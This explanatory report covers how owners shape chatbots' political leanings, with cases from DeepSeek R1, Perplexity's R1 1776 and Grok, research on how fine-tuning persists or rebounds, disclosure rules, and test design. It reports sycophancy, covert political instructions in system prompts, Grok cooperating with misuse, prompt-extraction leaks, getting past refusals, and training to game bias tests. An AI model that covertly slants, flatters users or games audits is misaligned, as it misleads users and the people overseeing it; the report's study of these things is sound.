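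R1 showed no suppression when the researchers asked it to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had vanished from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. The text supplied the facts and R1 didn't have to answer in its own voice, so this wasn't quite a contrary instruction, but it suggests that the training had tied suppression to direct questions rather than to the subject itself. Suppression also varied by language, from nearly all of the same questions in Chinese to 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

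An owner can impose a prompt or filter on everyone who uses its website, but not on people who download the model, because these changes are outside the weights. When Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's open model QwQ-32B themselves, it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website, so whatever Alibaba had added there was not in the weights.

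### Do models spring back?

Further training could unintentionally undo a change to a chatbot's opinions. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They divide it into resistance, which makes a pretrained model's behaviour hard to change, and rebound, which makes a model return faster the further it has moved from that behaviour.

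Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store, so the compression rate measures how well the model fits a dataset. Suppose a model has learned from a huge pretraining set *D*₁ and a small fine-tuning set *D*₂, and the owner then adds a still smaller set *D*₃ with different content. The fit to both earlier sets gets worse, but at different rates:

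loss of fit to *D*₂ ≈ constant × (size of *D*₁ ÷ size of *D*₂) × loss of fit to *D*₁

If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the fine-tuning set, the model should lose its fine-tuning on the order of 10,000 times as fast as its pretraining. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring more. However, the theorem assumes the model learns all three sets as one combined corpus. Owners train on them one after another.

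To test models' resistance to change, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models, saving each at three points during training. They then trained the earlier versions on answers from the later ones, and vice versa. Training a model back toward an earlier version produced a lower training loss than training it forward in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were large, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but others were negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

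To test rebound, they trained two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe replies. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than the others'. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

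High loss can explain the fast initial fall without a pull towards pretraining. A model that has learned to write only positive reviews gives negative ones a very low probability, so its loss on them is high and each training step changes the weights more. This doesn't easily explain why the most heavily trained models ended up lowest, so that result is the better evidence for rebound. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts the elasticity theory but similarly argues that the individual examples furthest from the model's current predictions do most to trigger the return.

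#### A 2026 reply

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account, in which the pull depends on the model's current answers. In its simplest form:

pull = −*s* × *N*₊ + (1 − *s*) × *N*₋

Here *s* is the probability that the model shows the trained behaviour. *N*₊ measures how little the wording varies among answers that show the behaviour, and *N*₋ does the same for all other answers. Each *N* is a sum of squared probabilities, so it equals 1 if the wording is always the same and 0.1 if ten wordings are equally likely. A negative result means further training tends to weaken the behaviour, unless the new examples support it.

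Suppose an owner has trained a chatbot to oppose a higher minimum wage in 90% of its answers, and *N*₋ is 0.1. If those answers all use the same words, the pull is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If they are split evenly among ten wordings, the pull is only −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. By this account, an opinion lasts longer if the owner trains on varied answers rather than one repeated wording.

The researchers tested the prediction with four sets of safe replies, ranging from a single fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safe behaviour faster, even when the later training used general instructions unrelated to safety. In the other direction, when training on harmful advice had made models misbehave broadly, a few training steps on harmless replies removed most of the misbehaviour. This is compatible with Ji and colleagues' theory, since these models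 were also returning to their original behaviour.

In the third experiment, Huang and colleagues trained models on a behaviour, reversed it until the models scored about the same as before the training, and then trained them on it again. The longer the original training had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour, so some effect of that training had remained in the weights without showing up in the behaviour test. If political opinions work the same way, a slant may be easy to bring back after an owner trains it out of a chatbot.

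Neither study tested political opinions. Both used models with at most 13 billion weights. Huang and colleagues say their experiments are consistent with the theory but don't directly measure the pull.

The political experiments only partly fit the theories. As elasticity would predict, it took a lot of data to overcome the values that Christian and colleagues' reward models had inherited from pretraining. But in Waight and colleagues' study, the few thousand state-scripted articles still affected Llama 2's answers after later training, even though the effect of such a small set should have been easy to erase if only size mattered. How long an opinion lasts therefore probably depends on both the amount of data and whether later training covers the same subject.

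### R1 1776

Because R1's weights were public, DeepSeek could not stop other companies from retraining it. In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, which it had trained to answer the questions R1 avoided. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to detect text about them. Perplexity used the classifier to select 40,000 prompts and fine-tuned R1 on questions paired with new answers.

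Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776* describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised reply. Perplexity presents the model as uncensored and says it remained on par with R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

Naseh and colleagues checked this with their 10,030 questions, and R1 1776 suppressed none of them. But its answers were not necessarily better. The researchers also got past R1's refusals and compared the two models' answers to 600 of the questions. GPT-4.1 judged R1's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and o3, another OpenAI model, did so in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests, which GPT-4.1 marked as false. However, the researchers were comparing Perplexity's model with their own method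 of getting answers from R1, and AI judges can be wrong about obscure facts.

A different test showed that the suppression could return when the model's weights were rounded. Companies often save memory by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which is called quantization. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. At full precision it refused none of ten groups of topics sensitive in China, but the 8-bit copy refused all ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public API had been running the quantized version. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

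Rager and colleagues show that rounding a model's weights can be enough to undo retraining, even though rounding involves no training. Perplexity's training had apparently moved the weights only just far enough to change the answers, so a small shift could bring the old behaviour back. This resembles the hidden trace in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but the two teams studied different models and neither showed that the cause was the same. Naseh and colleagues also used Perplexity's API but saw no suppression, perhaps because they tested a larger version or collected their answers after the fix.

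### When a new model replaces the old one

An owner has to repeat fine-tuning and preference training on a newly pretrained model, so an opinion may last through several models only because the owner trains it into each one.

DeepSeek's R1 may be an example of political constraints lasting through an update. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that the updated model, R1-0528, still had systematic political constraints, based on a test by the website SpeechMap.ai that put 50 questions sensitive in China to several Chinese models. The constraints could have survived in R1's weights, but DeepSeek was still subject to the same Chinese rules and had strong reason to train them in again. Comparing the two models' answers can't show which happened.

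#### Learning from an older model's answers

Opinions can also pass from one model to another through training text. In distillation, a developer fine-tunes a model on another model's answers, usually to give a small model some of a larger one's abilities. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models using about 800,000 examples. When Naseh and colleagues gave these models the questions that R1 suppressed, the models suppressed only 0.15 to 0.30% of them. Rager and colleagues, using other questions and a different definition of refusal, found that the largest of the six refused many topics sensitive in China. The distilled models therefore inherited some of R1's behaviour, but estimates of how much depend on the test.

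Naseh and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment. They took 1,000 reasoning examples, added a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan, and fine-tuned the small Qwen 2.5 7B on the mixture. They tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan:

- Ten stock answers made the model suppress 82% of its answers.
- Thirty stock answers raised this to 95.5%.
- Ten copies of one fixed refusal, used instead of R1's statements, produced 98.5%.

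The suppression also spread to other subjects sensitive in China. Scores on mathematics and science tests hardly fell, though the model more often skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions. The fixed refusal was the most efficient way to install the behaviour, but under Huang and colleagues' theory it should also wear off fastest. Nobody has tested that prediction in this case.

Thirty examples were less than 3% of the mixture. An owner who trains a new chatbot on an older one's output could therefore pass on the older one's political habits through a few answers that nobody removed. Filtering out political text would help, but the experiments on subliminal learning suggest it may not always be enough.

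### Left-leaning answers under conservative owners

If a lean can survive later training or pass between models, some chatbots will probably lean in a direction their owners don't want. A Washington Post test published in June 2026 seems to show this. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the results for six companies' models. Each model answered political questions in 30 words, and a reporter noted whether the answer presented a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

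| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Gab sells its chatbot to conservatives, yet the model gave only left-leaning arguments in half its answers and only right-leaning ones in 3%. Musk has complained for years about left-wing bias in AI, but Grok still gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than one-sided right-leaning ones. Most likely, the lean came from the pretraining text or from another developer's model, and the owners did not fully train it away. Grok's earlier shift to the left on social questions, under prompts that Musk's company had written, also fits this explanation.

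The evidence is much stronger for Gab than for Grok. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 30 questions. If the test had 30, Gab's model would have given 15 answers with only left-leaning arguments and one with only right-leaning arguments. Grok would have given 12 and 10, and chance or one reporter's judgement could easily produce a difference of two answers. Grok gave far more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test. If its earlier versions leaned further left, as Hall's raters thought, xAI may have changed the lean a good deal.

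There are other explanations for both results. A model limited to 30 words may have room for only one argument, and the evidence may favour the left-leaning position on some questions. Another set of questions might have produced a different balance. The Post may also have tested the models without their owners' usual system prompts, which would have hidden any conservative slant in those prompts. Part of Grok's slant may come from retrieval, since its preference for Republican candidates vanished when Parikh turned search off. An owner may also advertise a chatbot as conservative without having spent much on training it. To find out whether a lean persists, researchers would need to test the same model before and after its owner tried to remove that lean.

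### What stays on the web

A change can keep affecting a chatbot after its owner has completely reversed it, because other people have copied the chatbot's answers. On 8 July 2025, xAI removed the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts. Grok 4 came out the next day. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral posts in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported on 15 July, quoting xAI.

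The harmful instructions were no longer in the prompt, but the search tool still returned the posts they had produced. xAI edited the prompt again, telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching the web or X for them, and later added the words "even when asked", according to Willison. This stopped Grok from looking for the posts but left them on the web, where a search on a different question could still find them.

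The same posts, and the thousands of articles about them, could also end up in the pretraining text of later models, including those of other companies. Bad instructions that were in use for sixteen hours could then slightly affect models that never received them, unless developers know the text is there and filter it out.

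## What outsiders can see

In February 2025, X users found the line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI withdrew it. By mid-April, Grok had stopped naming the two men as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, but this time outsiders could see only that its answers had changed. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that Grok 2 and Grok 3 both gave the more cautious answer, even when the reporter rephrased the question. Since the two models have different weights, the most likely cause is something they shared, such as a prompt or a search tool, but xAI could also have retrained both.

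The table shows what usually becomes public about each lever.

| Lever | What some owners publish | What has come out in other ways | What outsiders have to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The main prompt, sometimes with a log of changes | Prompts that users get chatbots to repeat | Text the software adds to particular requests |
| Retrieval sources | Citations and, in some products, search queries | The blacklist in Grok's prompt | Whitelists and ranking rules |
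| Fine-tuning | A general description of the method | Little | The chosen examples |
| Rater guidelines | Behaviour specifications and constitutions | xAI's instructions to its tutors | How raters apply the rules |
| Pretraining data | Broad categories, or the whole corpus for a few open models | Little | The mixture, filters and repetitions |

### Published prompts

Anthropic has published the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, and it logs the changes. *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found nothing comparable in November 2025 for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. xAI, the other exception, put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, after the "white genocide" incident in May 2025 and promised to keep them up to date.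 The collection covered the Grok website, the bot on X, a feature that explains X posts, and the text xAI inserts before API requests.

A dated collection of system prompts lets outsiders see which words changed and when. In July 2025, when xAI tried to stop Grok 4 from adopting Musk's opinions, Willison could link to the new prompt line, which began "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". He later converted Anthropic's archive into dated files, so anyone can compare two versions of Claude's prompt line by line.

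xAI seems to have stopped updating its collection. In late September 2026, its GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last change to the prompts. xAI had updated several other projects there in August and September, and it had released Grok 4.20 and several later models since November. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI company that publishes the prompts of its user-facing chatbots. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, also praised Anthropic for publishing both its prompts and its specifications of model behaviour. It gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and xAI a D, though prompts are only one of the ten indicators behind that grade.

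### What a published prompt can leave out

A chatbot's software assembles the instructions afresh for each request:

text in use = published prompt + tool descriptions + additions for this request + unpublished changes

Tool descriptions cover what a model's search tool does and when to use it, so they can affect which sources the model reads. Anthropic's published prompts omit them, according to a report by Willison that the Future of Life Institute cites. The published prompts also don't apply to Claude's API. Text added for a particular request, such as stored memories, differs between conversations.

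xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 partly on the instruction to "tell it like it is". Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this text appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, so anyone who relied on that history would have missed it. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested that the software should publish each new version automatically. That would prevent delays and oversights, but outsiders would still have to trust that the live product used only the published file.

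Users can also ask a chatbot to repeat the text before their message. *System Prompts Leaks*, an unofficial collection, lists prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and "Grok 4.2". A model may paraphrase or invent this text, so a leak is more credible if several people get the same words in separate conversations.

Even identical text may come from a source other than the chatbot's own system prompt. In July 2025 a subscriber reported that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok 4, refused to show its prompt. This seemed to contradict an xAI engineer, who had written in a since-deleted post that "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". Willison later said the refusal might be a display fault. Another user had apparently obtained the prompt, but Willison warned that Grok 4 Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search.

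### Citations, specifications and data descriptions

A chatbot's citations show which pages it lists as sources, but not which pages the search tool rejected or whether the cited pages affected the answer. When Brookings gave Truth Search AI two political quizzes, the tool cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but its answers still placed it on the left. Many of the citations had little to do with what was asked. For a question on public funding for broadcasters, only one cited article was about public broadcasting, and the rest covered subjects such as education and the Chinese Communist Party.

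Behaviour specifications don't show what affected the answers either. When Fox News asked OpenAI about political bias in early 2026, a spokesperson pointed to the Model Spec. Readers can see that a rule has changed by comparing editions of such a document, but not whether the company has trained a model on the new rule. If Claude's answers changed while its published prompt stayed the same, outsiders could suspect a change in its training on character traits but could not see how much weight Anthropic had given each trait.

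Companies disclose least about training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers yearly, found that developers still tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquire data and what it contains. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the pretraining data as publicly available data, data from third parties and "data generated internally". The last phrase could describe the rewritten corpus Musk announced in 2025 or ordinary machine-written mathematics exercises.

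### Disclosure rules in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy. The order requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs", but it exempts judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A company can therefore sell the government a model with a political slant if users can readily find that out. Vendors may meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the model's "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation".

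Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the detailed guidance on 11 December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the director decides otherwise. It is not binding for national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the same rules to them where practicable.

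In every purchase, the agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer built and tested the product;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the rules.

None of these has to include the system prompt. An agency may also ask for the prompt, the types of output that filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and any training steps that affect factual accuracy. It can ask resellers what they have added to another company's model, including fine-tuning and system prompts.

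An agency can use these optional requests to learn a good deal about prompts and filters and something about training. The memorandum doesn't mention rater guidelines or source whitelists by name, although an agency could ask about the guidelines when it asks about later training. The only retrieval features it mentions are those that make a model cite its sources. Vought also tells agencies to avoid demanding weights and other sensitive technical data where practicable.

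The rules have two larger gaps. First, vendors make these disclosures to the agency, not the public, and they concern the product the agency buys, which may have a different prompt from the consumer app. Second, the ban covers only intentional slants. A company that accidentally moved a model to the left by fine-tuning it on business advice, as Graham and colleagues did in their experiments, would not have broken the ban.

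### Disclosure rules in the European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following an official template. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

This rule covers pretraining data, which companies otherwise disclose the least about. A summary could reveal that a developer had added a large partisan archive or stopped using a major newspaper. It would be less likely to reveal a change within a source, such as Tilde's deletion of certain topics from its Russian text, or a decision to train on some pages several times. Two hundred slanted fine-tuning answers would also be easy to miss in a summary of trillions of tokens. The rule doesn't cover system prompts, retrieval sources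 or rater guidelines, because they aren't training content.

For the most capable models, companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a report that describes how they intend the model to behave, lists the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and includes the system prompt (Measure 7.1, quoted by the Future of Life Institute). The public doesn't necessarily see this report.

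### Tracing a shift to a lever

Without such information, outsiders can easily misidentify the cause of a change. Brookings said fine-tuning most likely caused Grok's rightward shift in 2025, citing an answer about threats to Western civilisation that changed overnight. The New York Times replayed old prompts, and its results suggested that the system prompt was the cause instead. The speed of a change doesn't show which was responsible, because a small fine-tuning run can take minutes. A better test is to change one factor and keep the others fixed.

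#### Replaying old prompts

If the same model gives different answers under an old and a new prompt, the prompt is enough to cause the difference. When the owner has replaced both the prompt and the model, a tester needs to test each model with each prompt, which makes four combinations. The table uses invented figures to show three possible causes of a rise from 40% to 50% in right-leaning answers.

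| Cause of the rise | Old model, old prompt | Old model, new prompt | New model, old prompt | New model, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 40% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| The weights | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the two together | 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% |

The last pattern could arise if the new model follows instructions more closely, so that a line in the prompt that the old model mostly ignored now has an effect. The test fails if the prompt is incomplete or the owner has withdrawn the old model. Search should be off, or the retrieved pages kept the same, because the web also changes between the two dates.

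#### Switching search off

If a slant remains without search, retrieval can't be its only cause. If it disappears, as Grok's preference for Republican candidates did in Parikh's rerun, the slant depends on search. The test doesn't show which part of the search matters, and it fails if the model stops answering, as Grok mostly did.

#### Comparing the app with the API

Developers who use an API can usually write their own system prompt and leave out the consumer app's instructions. If the app's answers lean right and the API's don't, and both run the same version of the model, the cause is probably something in the app, such as its prompt, search tool, filters or stored memories. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports separate safety results for the API and the web version, so xAI evidently expects differences between them.

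But an API can have instructions of its own. According to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI adds a fixed prefix to API requests to remind the model of its safety policy, and also filters user input. The unseen tokens in Parikh's requests may have been a longer prefix of this kind. So if an app and an API give the same answers, both may be following the same hidden instruction.

#### Comparing base and tuned weights

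When a developer releases a model's weights both after pretraining and again after the later training, anyone can run the two versions on their own computer without the owner's prompts, filters or search tool. Any difference between the versions' answers must then come from the later training or from how the tester runs the models. To separate the effects of fine-tuning and preference training, the tester also needs a version saved between those stages.

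The comparison is less reliable for political questionnaires, because a model that has only been pretrained may continue the list of questions instead of answering them. The public service may also run a different copy of the model. Perplexity, for example, ran a version of R1 1776 with rounded weights, which refused questions that the full version answered.

These tests can suggest which method shaped a chatbot's answers, but not the decision behind it. In Bućan and colleagues' audit, authoritarian personas changed the seven models' answers on much the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.79. Similar training text, later training or hidden instructions could each explain this. The researchers leave the cause open because they could see only the models' inputs and outputs.

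### Grok 4.20

In early 2026 xAI began releasing a test version of Grok 4.20, which Musk promoted as "BASED", internet slang for stating unfashionable opinions without apology. Fox News describes the examples that he and others shared. Asked whether America is on stolen land, Grok answered no, ChatGPT and Claude ultimately answered yes, and Gemini called the matter complex. Grok also answered no when asked whether Trump is racist, while its rivals declined to answer yes or no. Asked whether Trump was right to authorise a strike on Iran, Grok answered yes and ChatGPT answered no.

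Grok's promoters chose these examples, which compare Grok with rival chatbots rather than with earlier versions of Grok. The examples are therefore weak evidence that the release changed Grok's political lean, and no evidence about which method xAI used. A spokesperson told Fox News that xAI had "engineered" Grok 4.20 "to pursue maximum truth", which could refer to any of the five methods.

xAI's system card of 7 April gives a little more detail. After pretraining, xAI gave the model extra training on selected knowledge and skills, then fine-tuned it and trained it on rewards from people and machines. It trained Grok to refuse clearly illegal requests without refusing too many "sensitive or controversial" ones. The card includes no test of political lean. The closest is a test of whether Grok changes its answer to suit the user's beliefs, for example about UFOs. It did so in 35% of paired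 conversations in its single-agent version, compared with 36% for Grok 4.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, again describes the training data in broad terms and lists no political test in its contents. It does disclose that Grok 4.5 wrote fine-tuning examples for its successor on science, software and office work. Political habits could pass from one model to the next in this way, though nothing in the card suggests that they did.

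A result in the Grok 4.20 card also makes the table's third pattern, a joint effect of prompt and model, more plausible. When a system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to Grok 4.20 following system prompts better. The same political instruction might therefore have had more effect on Grok 4.20 than on Grok 4.1.

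Outsiders could not easily test this. xAI's public collection of prompts dates from before the release, the leaked "Grok 4.2" prompt is unverified, and the system card mentions apps and an API but no downloadable weights. While Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 were both available, outsiders could still have asked them the same questions through the API, using their own system prompt. If xAI's own prefix had stayed the same, this would have shown whether the slant appeared without the app's instructions.

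### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose 40% of the old version's answers lean right and 50% of the new version's do. To detect this rise, a tester has to choose two error rates. A significance level of 5% means that if nothing has changed, the test will wrongly report a change one time in twenty. A power of 80% means that it will detect a real rise of this size four times in five. The number of independent answers needed from each version is then approximately

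*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the old share, *p*₂ is the new one, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the chosen error rates. Here that gives

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385

A slight variant of the formula gives 388, so a tester should plan for about 390 answers per version, or 780 in total. Detecting a smaller shift, from 40% to 45%, takes about 1,530 answers per version. With only 41 answers per version, a tester could reliably detect only a rise from 40% to about 70% or more.

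Asking 40 questions ten times each produces 400 answers, but they aren't independent. If a chatbot's first answer opposes gun control, the other nine probably will too, so the repeats add little information about its general politics.

Suppose the old version always leans right on 16 of the 40 questions, and the new version always leans right on those 16 and four more. Right-leaning answers rise from 160 to 200 out of 400. A tester who treats all the answers as independent would calculate that a rise this large happens by chance less than 1% of the time. But only four questions changed. If each change were equally likely to go left or right, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so the result could easily be chance.

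Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly is useful for measuring how much its answer varies. Bućan and colleagues' 63,700 answers came from only 70 questions. Those were enough to detect the very large shifts their personas caused, but ten more repeats of each would not show the models' views on a question the study didn't ask. Rewording a question also adds less information than asking about a new subject.

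The best design is to ask both versions a single set of several hundred different questions and count how many answers change in each direction. Using the same set for both cancels out differences in how partisan the questions are, so the tester may need fewer than 390. About 80 questions would be enough if every changed answer moved to the right, but more are needed when answers move in both directions, as Grok's did in the summer of 2025.

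### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory disclosure is that people can allow for a chatbot's slant only if they know about it. Hidden instructions moved many participants in Fisher and colleagues' experiment towards their chatbot's politics. Voluntary publication depends on the owner choosing to continue it, and xAI did not update its public collection of prompts for at least ten months. Disclosure can also help get mistakes corrected quickly, because users can object to a specific line in a prompt, as they did in February 2025.

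Trade secrecy is a weak reason for companies to withhold system prompts, since Anthropic publishes its own and xAI released Grok's under a licence that lets others reuse them. It is a stronger reason to withhold training data and rater guidelines, which cost far more to produce and could help a competitor build a similar model. As a compromise, companies could let an independent auditor inspect this material in confidence, though the public would then have to trust the auditor.

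Disclosing the exact questions in a bias test can also let a company train its chatbot to do well on them without changing its other answers. But if the test is secret, outsiders can't check it. An auditor could publish the method and some sample questions, keep the remaining questions private and replace them regularly.

An owner could also get around rules that cover only the system prompt by deleting a political instruction from it and fine-tuning the model to behave the same way. The published prompt would then look neutral, and the slant would be harder to trace. To prevent this, the rules would have to cover political changes to training as well, or require tests of the finished chatbot regardless of what the owner discloses.

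Security justifies withholding some instructions more than others. Someone who knows which words a filter blocks can avoid them, and a detailed description of a chatbot's tools may help an attacker misuse those tools. Disclosing an instruction to distrust the media or avoid taking sides poses no comparable risk, so a company could publish its political instructions and keep its security rules private. Readers would then need assurance that the private part contained no political instructions, which an auditor with access to the whole prompt could provide.
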